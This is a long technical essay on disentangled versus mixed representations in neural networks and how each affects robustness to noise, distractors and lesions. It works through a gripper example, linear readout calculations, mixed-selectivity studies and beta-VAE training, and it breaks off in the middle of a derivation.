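# Separated internal representations and the robustness of neural networks to noise, distraction and damage

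## What it means for representations to be separate and for a network to be robust

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation. The layers between input and output, called hidden layers, carry information about many things at once, such as what object an image shows, where it is and how it is lit. Later parts of the network have to pick out the information relevant to their task. Some researchers expect a network to cope better with noise, clutter and damage if it keeps these pieces of information apart, while others expect it to cope better if each piece is spread over many units. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "separate" can refer to at least four properties and "robust" can refer to several tests.

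### A small agent as an example

Suppose an agent (a program that observes and acts) has to pick up objects that vary in size, *s*, and position, *p*. A camera image feeds into a hidden layer of two units, and a later part of the network uses their output to set how wide the gripper opens. Choosing the right width requires only the object's size.

The *representation* is the pattern of activity over the two hidden units. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) use the word in this sense in *Representation Learning*, to mean which features respond to an input and how much. The *readout* is the part that sets the gripper. Here it is a single unit that adds up the two activations with fixed weights, but in a larger system it could be a whole decision-making network. *Factors* are properties that vary in the data, such as size and position. The layer has two units, so its activity is a point in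 a plane. Changing only the size moves that point along a line, which is the *subspace* for size. A factor such as colour may need a subspace of two or three dimensions. A *module* is a part of a network that has its own parameters and exchanges limited information with the rest, such as a vision part that passes a few numbers to an arm controller.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish disentangled variables from disentangled representations. Suppose a warehouse keeps its large boxes on the left. Size and position are then correlated in the data, but the variables still count as disentangled because a box can be moved without changing its size. The representation is disentangled only if each part of it depends on at most one factor and stays the same when someone changes the others. A network trained on this warehouse might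 judge size partly from position, and a test in the same warehouse would hardly reveal it. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) surveys the existing definitions of disentanglement, finds none that is widely agreed on, and notes that the usual ones assume independent factors, which real data seldom provide.

### Four properties that share one name

The simplest arrangement gives each factor its own unit, so that h₁ = s and h₂ = p. The readout puts a weight of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the second. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, gives the example of a light switch in a video of a room, where flipping the switch changes every pixel but only one number in a representation that has a unit for "lights on". *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) repeats a more general version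 from Locatello and colleagues, in which each factor belongs to exactly one group of coordinates and no two groups overlap.

Now turn the whole code by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (s − p)/√2  h₂ = (s + p)/√2

After the rotation, both units respond to both factors, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, and neither unit alone gives the size or the position. The two factors still have separate directions, however. When *s* grows, the activity moves along (1, 1), and when *p* grows, it moves along the perpendicular direction (−1, 1). A readout with a weight of 1/√2 on each unit still recovers *s* exactly, because it computes (s − p + s + p)/2 = s.

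*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) makes the same point about networks that compress and reconstruct images. A rotated code reconstructs them just as well, but its individual units lose their meaning. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) adds that a factor can be read out under any rotation as long as the factors are linearly independent, meaning that no factor's direction is a combination of the others'. A linear readout without noise therefore does not need the directions to be at 90 degrees to each other, though the angle starts to matter when there is noise.

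Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, built their definition on subspaces for this reason. They start from transformations of the world, such as moving an object in a grid or changing its colour. Under their definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of transformation changes only its own subspace. The axes of a subspace may point anywhere. The definition also rules out some separations. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order, so no representation can give rotation about each of the three axes its own subspace in this sense, although rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

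A code can be disentangled by the subspace definition but entangled by the unit definition, and the two definitions can disagree in real measurements. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared 159 neurons from a face area of the macaque brain with the units of a β-VAE, a network that learns to reconstruct images through a narrow layer, with a penalty that pushes that layer's units towards independence. Single network units matched single neurons well. The match fell sharply when the researchers replaced the recorded responses with linear mixtures of them, even though a linear readout can undo any invertible mixture. The score tests individual units and doesn't measure whether the parts downstream were any safer.

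Functions can also be separate. The agent might have one module that judges objects and another that plans the arm's path, each with its own weights. The first module could still thoroughly mix size and position, while a network without modules could keep them on different units. The terms for these two kinds of separation are not used consistently. Whitney uses "disentangled" both for image factors and for a network that assigns subtasks to different functions. In *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021), "modularity" means that each dimension of a representation encodes at most one factor, which doesn't require the network to have modules.

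The remaining property is the distance between the activity patterns for different states of a factor. Suppose the gripper has only two settings, one for small objects and one for large. The gap between the activity patterns for small objects and those for large ones protects the choice of setting, because noise has to push the activity past the boundary between them to change it. Small and large are two states of one factor, and the gap between them can be wide whether or not position has its own direction. A rotation preserves all distances, so it preserves this property as well. Bengio and colleagues describe a related assumption about data, which they call "natural clustering", that examples of different classes lie in separate regions with few examples in between.

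### Noise, distractors and lesions

A claim that a network is robust has to name the disturbance, its strength and the performance score that should stay stable, because a network can withstand one disturbance and fail under another. For example, a network that controls a gripper may work in dim light but fail when one hidden unit stops working.

*Noise* is random change, and its effect depends on where it enters the network. Noise in the camera image passes through every layer before the hidden one, and those layers may shrink or amplify it. Noise in the activations changes the representation directly. If noise in the weights occurs once and stays, it distorts the code for every input in the same way, for instance by tilting it slightly so that some information about position leaks into the size readout.

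A *distractor*, such as a second object in view or a patterned background, has structure. Averaging over many units or camera frames cancels independent noise, but it does little against a distractor that shifts the activity in the same direction every time. For the gripper, position is a distractor, although the arm needs it. Marconato and colleagues' definition of content-style separation suits this case. It requires the part of the representation that carries the relevant factors to stay unchanged when the irrelevant factors change. The reverse is not required, so the part that carries position may change with size. Several relevant factors may also be mixed with one another. This requirement is much weaker than full disentanglement, but it is enough for a gripper.

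A *lesion* is the deliberate removal or scrambling of units, directions or modules. Lesions affect the two codes in the example differently. The table shows the size readout's output if its weights stay the same.

| | Factors on different units | Same code turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both units intact | s | s |
| First unit set to zero | 0 | (s + p)/2 |
| Second unit set to zero | s | (s − p)/2 |

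When each factor has its own unit, losing a unit either removes the size signal completely or leaves it intact. In the rotated code, losing either unit leaves the readout with half of the size signal and adds an error from position. If size and position are uncorrelated, average zero and vary equally, the mean squared error averaged over the two possible lesions is half the variance of *s* for both codes. By this measure, they are equally robust to losing a random unit. But a test that removes only the second unit will show the code with separate units to be perfectly robust, while the rotated code does better in the worst case.

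### Whether the readout stays frozen

The table applies to a frozen readout, which keeps the weights it had before the disturbance. An experimenter can instead refit the readout by training new weights for it on the disturbed representation, leaving the hidden layer unchanged. The same network can count as robust under one procedure and not under the other.

Suppose that a change in the earlier layers turns the unit-by-unit code into the rotated one. The frozen readout still takes everything from the first unit and now computes (s − p)/√2, so the gripper opens wrongly whenever the object moves. But no information has been lost, so a refitted readout recovers the size exactly. Suppose instead that the agent has a third unit that duplicates the size, and that the readout ignores it. If the first unit is removed, the frozen readout receives no information about the size, while a refitted one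 can recover it from the third unit.

Refitting the readout tests whether the information survives in a form the readout can use, while freezing it tests whether the system still works as built. An agent that loses a unit in the middle of a task cannot refit its readout, so the frozen readout is the relevant test of robustness in use. The refitted result still helps diagnose failures. If both readouts fail, the information has probably been lost or has taken a form that this kind of readout cannot use. If only the frozen readout fails, the representation and readout no longer match, and some retraining may fix the problem.

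### Where the two expectations came from

The case for spreading information across many units took its modern form in 1986 with *parallel distributed processing*, a school that modelled thought as activity in networks of simple units. Its members were inspired by the brain, where performance tends to decline gradually as neurons die, whereas one broken instruction can stop a conventional program. They called this gradual decline graceful degradation. For example, if four input units each contribute a quarter of an output unit's activation, removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0.75, which still has the right sign.

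Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, described a scheme in which a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. They recognised that overlapping patterns interfere with one another and that orthogonal patterns would not. They did not want to eliminate interference altogether, because overlap also lets a network generalise. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also comes to expect, to some degree, that gorillas do, because the patterns for the two animals overlap.

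The opposite intuition, that boundaries contain disturbances, is older. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described two watchmakers whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. One assembled each watch in a single run, and it fell to pieces whenever he put it down to answer the telephone. The other built stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he lost only a little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a one in a hundred chance of interruption at each part, the first man would take about four thousand times as long per watch. The parable is about interrupted assembly, so applying it to faults in a finished machine takes a further step. Simon's idea of a "nearly decomposable" system is closer to that case. Parts within a subsystem interact strongly, while the subsystems interact only weakly, like rooms with well-insulated walls between them. Each room's temperature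 changes independently in the short run, but over days heat passes through the walls. On this account, a boundary delays and blurs a disturbance but does not stop it permanently.

In psychology, the modular view is most closely associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) defended a version of the claim that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features by which he characterised a module, two of which bear on robustness. One is informational encapsulation, meaning that a module draws on little information from outside itself, which would keep distractors out. The other is that modules break down in characteristic, specific ways, so damage would show up in one function at a time.

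The two camps partly agreed. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

The term "disentangling" has a different history in machine learning. Higgins and colleagues (2018) trace the idea of a code with one feature per factor back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and note that the word was applied to it much later. Some vision researchers had used the word to mean discarding nuisances such as lighting. In 2012, Bengio and colleagues distinguished invariant features, which discard information the current task does not need, from disentangled features, which keep it in a separate place. They recommended keeping as much as practical, since nobody can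 know in advance which factors a later task will need.

They also expected a direct benefit, a representation "significantly more robust" to the rich, structured variation of natural data. Their example was a scene in which shadows falling across objects create the illusion of edges. This claim covers distractors in the input, but not noise in the weights or the loss of units.

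## Why separation can protect a readout, and when mixing protects it better

Bengio and colleagues expected disentangled features to withstand structured variation in the input. A short calculation shows that, for a linear readout, how far this holds depends on the angle between the target's direction and the distractor's, how strongly the distractor varies, and how much noise the layer carries. The case for mixing is also correct, under different assumptions about the factors and the readout.

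### Leakage and cancellation

Take the gripper again, with size as the target and position as the distractor. The activity of the hidden layer is

x = a·u + b·v + n

Here *a* is the object's size and *b* is its position. The vectors u and v have length 1 and give the directions in which the activity moves when size and position change, respectively, and θ is the angle between them. The last term, n, is noise, which is independent across units and has variance σ² in each. Position has mean zero and variance s². Size has variance 1, so the other variances are relative to it.

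The simplest readout puts its weights along u. Its output is a + b cos θ plus noise of variance σ², so a fraction cos θ of the position signal leaks into the output. The leak is 0% at 90 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and 87% at 30 degrees.

A readout can avoid the leak by pointing at right angles to v. It then picks up only a fraction sin θ of the size signal, so it has to divide its output by sin θ to restore the scale. Without noise, this recovers the size exactly, but the division also multiplies any noise by 1/sin θ. That factor is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and about 3.9 at 15 degrees.

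Radio engineers meet the same problem when two phones transmit at once with overlapping waveforms. In their lecture notes *Linear Multiuser Detector*, Liu and Vinnakota (2005) give the noise variance of the cancelling receiver as σ²/(1 − ρ²), where the overlap ρ corresponds to cos θ. They point out that the simple receiver is preferable when the interfering signal is weak enough. For the gripper, the two readouts have the same squared error when the distractor's strength s equals σ/sin θ, and the cancelling readout is better for any stronger distractor. The cancelling readout's error does not depend on the distractor's strength, so a builder who cannot predict that strength may prefer it even where it is not the best on average.

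But cancelling uses up dimensions. Liu and Vinnakota require the signals to be linearly independent, and a layer with two units can hold only two independent directions. The gripper's readout can therefore cancel position but has no dimension left to cancel colour as well.

### The best compromise

The best linear readout subtracts some of the distractor, but not all of it. Its weights point along

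u − [s²/(s² + σ²)] cos θ · v

and it reaches a squared signal-to-noise ratio, counting the leaked distractor as noise, of

(1/σ²) [1 − s² cos²θ/(s² + σ²)]

*Fundamentals of Wireless Communication*, a textbook, states that in general this kind of filter, which minimises the mean squared error, also maximises the ratio for every user. An exercise from TU Berlin derives the two-signal version and expresses it as the ratio without interference multiplied by a penalty for the interference. When the distractor is weak compared with the noise, the subtracted term vanishes and the readout points along u. When the noise is weak, the readout cancels the distractor completely.

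Suppose the angle is 30 degrees, position varies as much as size (s = 1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The readout along u has an error variance of 0.75 from position and 0.25 from noise, for a total of 1. The cancelling readout has no error from position, but its noise variance rises from 0.25 to 1, so both readouts have a squared ratio of 1. The compromise subtracts 80% as much of v as full cancellation would and has a squared ratio of 4 × (1 − 0.75/1.25) = 1.6. The table gives the squared ratios at other angles, with the same distractor and noise.

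| Angle | Readout along u | Cancelling readout | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 80° | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 60° | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 30° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 15° | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Widening the angle from 30 to 60 degrees doubles the best ratio, while the last ten degrees before 90 add only about 2.5%, so exact right angles add little if the readout can learn to cancel the distractor. The last ten degrees matter more for a readout that cannot adapt. If the distractor is three times as strong (s = 3), the ratio for the readout along u drops to 1.9 at 80 degrees, less than half its value at 90, while the ratio for the cancelling readout is still 3.9.

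### Noise that looks like the target

The calculation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, but in real layers it often isn't, and noise along u is the most harmful. If the gripper's camera drifts closer to the table, every object looks larger, and the activity moves exactly as it would for a larger object. No angle between the size and position directions prevents this error. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, describe the same limit in the brain. When fluctuations shared across neurons have the same effect as a small change in the stimulus, adding neurons cannot remove the resulting error.

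Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, included noise of this kind in a theory that covers many tasks at once. Each task divides the possible combinations of factor values into two classes with a flat boundary, and a linear readout learns the division from a limited number of labelled examples. Four properties of the activity determine the average error: how strongly it responds to the factors, how many dimensions it spans, how much the directions of different factors overlap, and how much noise lies along those directions. As the number of examples grows, the error due to weak responses or too few dimensions shrinks to zero, but the error due to overlap or to noise along the factors' directions remains.

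In this theory, the best code represents each factor along a direction perpendicular to the others. It uses less activity for the factors least informative about the tasks when training examples are scarce, and more when they are plentiful. The theory's predicted errors matched those of readouts trained on artificial networks and on recordings from macaque visual areas.

The theory's readout, though, learns by a simple Hebbian rule. With balanced classes, this rule points the weights from the average activity of one class to the average of the other, without correcting for overlap. Some of the permanent error from overlapping directions therefore comes from the learning rule. A readout that learned to cancel the overlap would remove the leak but amplify noise, as in the table above. The result supports strict separation most strongly for readouts that learn quickly by crude rules.

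### How mixing moves codes apart

So far the factors have been continuous and the readout linear. If each factor takes only a few values, a network can use *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, in which a unit responds only to a particular combination of values, such as "large and on the left". Unlike the earlier 45-degree rotation, a nonlinear mixture can increase the distances between activity patterns.

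Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, calculated how much better mixing protects a readout. They compared codes at equal energy, defined as the sum of the squared activations. Without a limit like this, any code could overcome the noise by scaling up its activations. In an artificial network, a normalisation step that fixes the overall size of the activity has the same effect as this limit.

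Their stimuli have K factors with n possible values each. A code of order O has one unit for every combination of values of every set of O factors. Order 1 is the separate code, with units for "large" and for "left". At order K, each unit responds to one complete state, such as "large, left and red". For a given stimulus, one unit is active in each set of factors, so the energy equals the number of such sets, "K choose O". The errors a readout is most likely to make are between the two closest patterns, which differ in a single factor. Changing that factor affects only the sets that contain it, and there are "K − 1 choose O − 1" of those. In each of them one unit switches off and another switches on, which adds 2 to the squared distance. Dividing the squared distance by the energy leaves

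(minimum distance)² / energy = 2O/K

The ratio is proportional to the order. Changing one factor alters only 1/K of the activity in a separate code, but all of it in a fully mixed code. With three factors and an energy of 3, the minimum distances for orders 1, 2 and 3 are 1.41, 2 and 2.45.

Johnston and colleagues simulated codes with random noise in the units and an ideal readout. Codes with higher-order mixing made fewer errors at every noise level where performance was neither perfect nor at chance. At low noise, the separate code made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

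### Three binary factors at equal energy

Suppose the gripper's objects are small or large, on the left or right, and red or blue. A separate code can assign one unit to each factor, with activations of +1 and −1. The eight possible states then sit at the corners of a cube. Each has an energy of 3, and neighbouring corners are 2 apart. A fully mixed code gives each state a pattern of length √3 at right angles to all the others, which requires eight dimensions instead of three. The energy is still 3, but every pair of states is √6, or about 2.45, apart.

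The size of the mixed code's advantage depends on whether activations can be negative. Neurons cannot have negative firing rates, so the codes of Johnston and colleagues use only zeros and positive values. This puts neighbouring states 1.41 apart in the separate code and 2.45 apart in the mixed code. If both codes can use negative values, the distance in the separate code rises to 2, but the mixed code also improves. Subtracting the average of its eight patterns from each of them saves energy without changing any distance, and scaling the result back up to an energy of 3 puts the states 2.62 apart, in seven dimensions.

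Noise carries the activity past the midpoint between two patterns with probability Q(d/2σ), where *d* is the distance between them, σ is the noise level, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. At noise 0.5, the separate code misreads size with probability Q(2), or 2.3%. In the mixed code, the chance of crossing the midpoint toward any one wrong state is only Q(2.45), or 0.7%, but four of the seven wrong states have the wrong size. Adding the probabilities for those four gives an upper limit of 2.9%. The exact figure is lower, at 2.2%, because the sum counts some noise patterns more than once. At noise 0.4, the separate code misreads size 0.6% of the time, and the mixed code does so 0.38% of the time, with an upper limit of 0.44%.

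The table also gives the chance of getting at least one of the three factors wrong. A nearest-code readout picks whichever of the eight patterns is closest to the activity.

| Code and readout | Noise 0.4: size wrong | Noise 0.4: any factor wrong | Noise 0.5: size wrong | Noise 0.5: any factor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one linear unit per factor | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Mixed, nearest code | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
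| Mixed and centred, nearest code | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Mixed, one linear unit per factor | 6% | 18% | 11% | 30% |

Mixing with a nearest-code readout is clearly better for recovering the whole state. An error in the separate code usually affects only one factor, so errors in different factors add up to many states with at least one factor wrong. The mixed code tends to make fewer errors, but each one can corrupt several factors at once.

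For a single factor, which code makes fewer errors depends on the noise. At a noise of 0.5, the separate code and the uncentred mixed code have almost the same error rate. At 0.6, the separate code does better, with 4.8% errors against 5.6%. If the mixed code is centred, the separate code does better only above a noise of about 0.7. Above that level, the mixed code's larger number of wrong states outweighs the extra distance to each of them.

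The bottom row of the table, which matters most to a builder, shows that the mixed code does far worse than the separate one when the readout is a single linear unit per factor. To determine whether the object is large, that readout has to add up the activity of all eight units, so it collects noise from all of them while only one carries the signal. To benefit from the extra distance, a readout has to compute a weighted sum for each of the eight states, compare the sums and look up the size that belongs to the winning state. Johnston and colleagues' claim that linear decoders also benefit from mixing is therefore true of a decoder that compares one sum per state, but not of one that forms a single sum per factor.

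### Tasks that need a combination

A linear readout can still need mixing when its target is a combination of factors. Suppose the gripper should use a soft grip for small red objects and large blue ones, and a firm grip for the rest. No weighted sum of separate size and colour units can implement this exclusive-or (XOR) rule, even without noise, but a weighted sum of units for the four size-colour combinations can. Panzeri and colleagues describe this as the main benefit of nonlinear mixing, because the extra dimensions let later brain areas extract more kinds of information linearly.

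Keeping every combination of inputs available uses more units than necessary if only one combination matters. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned an XOR rule in which colour and shape together predicted a reward. Early in training, a linear decoder could recover colour, shape and their combination from the activity. By the end, decoding of colour and shape had declined, but decoding of the combination had not. In the team's simulations, a population devoted to the combination needed fewer units for a stable readout than a randomly mixed one and was more robust to noise, but colour and shape themselves were no longer available. So a system with one fixed task may be more robust if it separates the variable the task depends on from everything else, even when that variable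 combines factors a human would name separately.

### Limits on the advantage of mixing

The calculations for mixed codes assume that the noise arises in the coding units themselves. Noise in their inputs can have a different effect, because a unit that responds to a combination fires wrongly if any one of its inputs is wrong. Johnston and colleagues found that codes of all orders suffered equally when input noise shifted a factor to a neighbouring value. But when the noise flipped inputs at random, codes with more mixing could do worse, and the fully mixed code had the higher error rate once the noise in its own units was low.

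Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, saw a similar fragility in a network of 1,000 units with fixed random connections, where only the readout learned. The task was to find which of four targets gave a reward and keep choosing it. Without noise, 99% of the units responded to a three-way combination of the chosen target, the phase of the task and the moment within the trial. With noise of standard deviation 1 on the inputs, only about 15% did, while 95% still responded to the choice of target. Performance fell along with the three-way mixing. Enel and colleagues do not treat this as proof that one caused the other, and the noise may have damaged both.

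The size of errors matters as well as their number. In a fully mixed code, every wrong state is equally close to the correct one, so an error in reading a continuous quantity such as size can be large or small. In a separate code, misreading one factor doesn't affect the others. When Johnston and colleagues scored the codes by squared error instead of the number of errors, separate and lightly mixed codes did best at low energy, and the fully mixed code did best only at high energy. Giving each unit a wider range of preferred values reduced the squared error, because neighbouring states then had similar patterns.

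Mixing also takes more units. Ten binary factors need 20 units in the order-1 code and 1,024 in the fully mixed one. A partly mixed code that covers all pairs of the ten factors needs only 180 and, at equal energy, puts the closest states 1.41 times as far apart as the order-1 code does. Johnston and colleagues also counted a fixed amount against the total budget for each unit, active or not. On that basis, some mixed code beats the separate one whenever the budget exceeds n²K² times that amount, where n²K² is 400 for the ten binary factors.

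*Optimal dynamic coding by mixed-dimensionality neurons in the head-direction system of bats* (Finkelstein, Ulanovsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a related result for two continuous factors, the horizontal and vertical angles of a bat's head. It compares a population in which each neuron responds to one angle with one in which each neuron responds to a combination of both, where both populations fire the same number of spikes. With many neurons and plenty of time, the combined code's error was smaller by a factor of √2. With few neurons, the separate code had the smaller error because its broadly responsive cells covered all possible directions, while the combined code left gaps.

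The combined code had an even larger advantage when there was very little time to read the activity. A separate code needs spikes from both groups of neurons within the same short window, and one group may stay silent. In the recordings, many cells did switch from responding to one angle to responding to a combination when the bat turned its head quickly. Heavy noise favoured the separate code in the three-factor example, but that example concerned a single factor and continuous activations, while the bat code has to convey both angles in a handful of spikes. Whether mixing helps when noise is high therefore depends on the type of noise and the quantity that the readout needs.

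### What to separate, and how strictly

Separation is better for a gripper that reads a continuous size through a linear unit, with position as a strong distractor. Mixing is better for a controller that must identify the complete state from a modest number of possibilities, has a readout that can compare them all, and receives clean inputs but has noisy activations. If such a controller needs only one factor, mixing helps when the noise is low but stops helping as it rises.

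A network can use mixed codes in some layers and separate codes in others. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) studied networks that have to handle new combinations of familiar factors while keeping their activity low. When the mapping from input to output was linear, these constraints led to completely separate codes. With nonlinear mappings, mixed units appeared but gradually gave way to separate ones in the layers closer to the output. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman also penalise activity, but they favour mixed codes because they measure how well a code survives noise, not how well it extends to new combinations. They acknowledge that a fully mixed code may be hard to generalise from, since every pattern is equally far from every other. With such a code, a readout that learns to identify large objects from red examples on the left learns nothing about how to identify large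 blue objects on the right.

The same consideration is a reason not to separate everything as strictly as possible. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) studied macaques choosing between two risky offers, one on the left and one on the right. In all five brain regions examined, the values of the two offers occupied different subspaces, but these were not fully perpendicular. The related paper *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* explains that this partial separation keeps track of which value belongs to which side, while a readout that has learned value on one side still partly works on the other. It also reports that the animals chose more accurately in sessions with stronger separation. This is a correlation, and only experiments that change the angle between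 the subspaces can show whether the separation caused the improvement.

In the linear calculation, the fraction of one signal that reaches the other's readout is cos θ. At 60 degrees, a readout trained on the left offer receives half of the value signal from the right one. This transfer makes it harder to tell the two offers apart but helps the readout learn what value means. Position doesn't help set the width of a gripper, so the best angle in that case is 90 degrees. When two factors share a meaning, such as the sizes of objects in the left and right hand, the benefit of a smaller angle may outweigh some leakage.

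## Training methods that separate representations

Ordinary training scores only a network's outputs, so it does not necessarily favor representing factors such as size and position in separate units. If a later layer can undo a 45-degree rotation, a rotated code that mixes the two factors scores exactly as well as a code with one factor per unit. A method that separates factors has to favor the second code. Some methods use noise or limits on the activations, some use several tasks at once, and some use labels that determine which units learn from which data.

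### Noise in the code

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns to compress images and rebuild them. For each unit in its narrow middle layer, an encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ. The network then draws a value

z = μ + σε

where ε is standard normal noise, independent for each unit, and a decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Training maximises the average of

log p(x | z) − β · KL

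Here log p(x | z) is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of z for that image is from standard normal noise. Each unit contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only if the unit outputs pure noise regardless of the image. The KL term therefore penalizes units for carrying information about the image. The weight of this penalty, β, is 1 in a standard VAE and usually greater than 1 in a β-VAE.

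*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a two-part hypothesis for why a larger weight on the KL term separates factors. First, the encoder lowers the KL term by letting the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another. These errors harm reconstruction least when the images are similar, so similar images end up with nearby codes. This pressure alone still allows the code to rotate, which would mix factors across units. Second, factors differ in how much they affect reconstruction. A position error of a few pixels ruins a pixel-by-pixel match, while other errors do less harm. The encoder therefore benefits from encoding some factors more precisely than others. Because the noise is independent across units, it can do this only by putting those factors on different units.

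The gripper's two factors show how large the effect is. Suppose that a good reconstruction tolerates a noise variance of 0.01 in size and 0.25 in position, and that each unit has a total variance of 1. A unit's average KL is then −½ ln σ², where σ² is its noise variance. With one factor per unit, the total KL is 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). In the rotated code, the noise variance in the recovered size is the average of the two units' noise variances, so both units need a variance of 0.01, and the total KL rises to 4.6 nats. If both factors needed the same precision, the two codes would have the same total KL, and there would be no pressure to separate the factors. Yet Burgess and colleagues found horizontal and vertical position on separate units after training on coloured shapes, even though the two matter equally in most images, so unequal precision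 cannot be the whole explanation.

Their experiments support the idea that factors enter the code in order of importance. They gave a simplified model the true factors of white shapes on a black background and slowly raised the amount of information it could transmit. Below 5 nats, it transmitted only position. It added size at about 6 nats, and the rebuilt images showed the correct shape by 15.4 nats and the correct rotation by 23.8. In another test, a standard VAE spread the two coordinates of a moving blob over four units, and small steps in the code sometimes made the rebuilt blob jump. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two units, and the blob moved smoothly.

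The β-weighted penalty on the KL also causes the method's typical failures, which are blurred images and collapsed units. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that, for a decoder with Gaussian noise, weighting the KL by β is equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance of the data by β. A higher β therefore makes the decoder fit the images more loosely, which explains the blur. A unit can also collapse, meaning that it carries almost no information about the input. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts a unit as collapsed if its average KL is below a small threshold. Burgess and colleagues reduced the blur by penalising the gap between the KL and a target instead of the KL itself, and they raised the target from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps.

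Another remedy is to penalise only the dependence between units. The *total correlation* is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the code over all images and the product of the individual units' distributions. It is zero if the units are independent. For two normally distributed units with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8. This penalty discourages units from repeating each other's information without limiting how much information each unit carries.

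Anyone using this penalty should check the total correlation of the means μ, not just that of the noisy samples z, because a readout usually receives the mean. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) measured both in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. As they strengthened the penalties, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, but that of the means generally rose, except with a method that directly penalises correlation between the means. Independent noise weakens correlation, so the samples can look independent even when the means are correlated.

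### What images alone cannot settle

Even a total correlation of zero does not identify the factors. For example, if size and position are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the rotated units (s − p)/√2 and (s + p)/√2 are also independent and normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. Such a transformation can be built by stretching each factor until it has a normal distribution, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

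Suppose one image generator starts from size and position, while another starts from the transformed variables, converts them back to size and position, and then draws the same picture. Both produce exactly the same distribution of images. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two generators, so the code it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one generator's variables.

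Despite the theorem, a method can succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions, such as the independent noise of the β-VAE, happen to suit the data. To test how well such assumptions work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team also found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors, so although a β-VAE can be trained without labels, some are needed to choose which trained network to keep.

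Knowing which factor changed is often enough to train a separated representation, even without knowing the factor's value. Whitney trained a VAE on batches of images in which only one factor varied, such as the angle of a face. When the angle varied, he replaced the output of every unit except the one reserved for the angle with that output's batch average, so the angle unit had to account for all the differences between the images. Only the angle unit received an error signal from the reconstruction, while the training nudged the others towards their averages. The method also worked on chairs that the network had never seen, but not equally well. Some turned smoothly when he changed the angle unit, while others jumped between a few views.

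A gripper's builder can often collect such batches easily, for instance by photographing one object in many positions. Size then stays the same within each batch while position varies, so the network cannot learn to infer size from position. It could learn to do so from images of a warehouse that keeps its large boxes on the left.

### Many tasks at once

Task labels can replace information about factors. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) study a network that receives a series of noisy observations of the same D factors, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. The network then has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a flat boundary the true factor values lie on, such as whether the size exceeds 0.2.

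Their theorem concerns an optimal network, one that outputs the correct probabilities given the observations. The network's internal state must contain the best available estimate of every factor if there are at least D tasks, their boundaries span all D factors, and the observations contain noise. With an ordinary S-shaped output function, a linear readout can closely approximate that estimate. As the number of randomly chosen tasks grows far beyond D, the readout directions for different factors become perpendicular.

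The proof works by turning probabilities into distances. After t observations with noise level σ, a correct probability y places the estimate at a distance of

(σ/√t) · Φ⁻¹(y)

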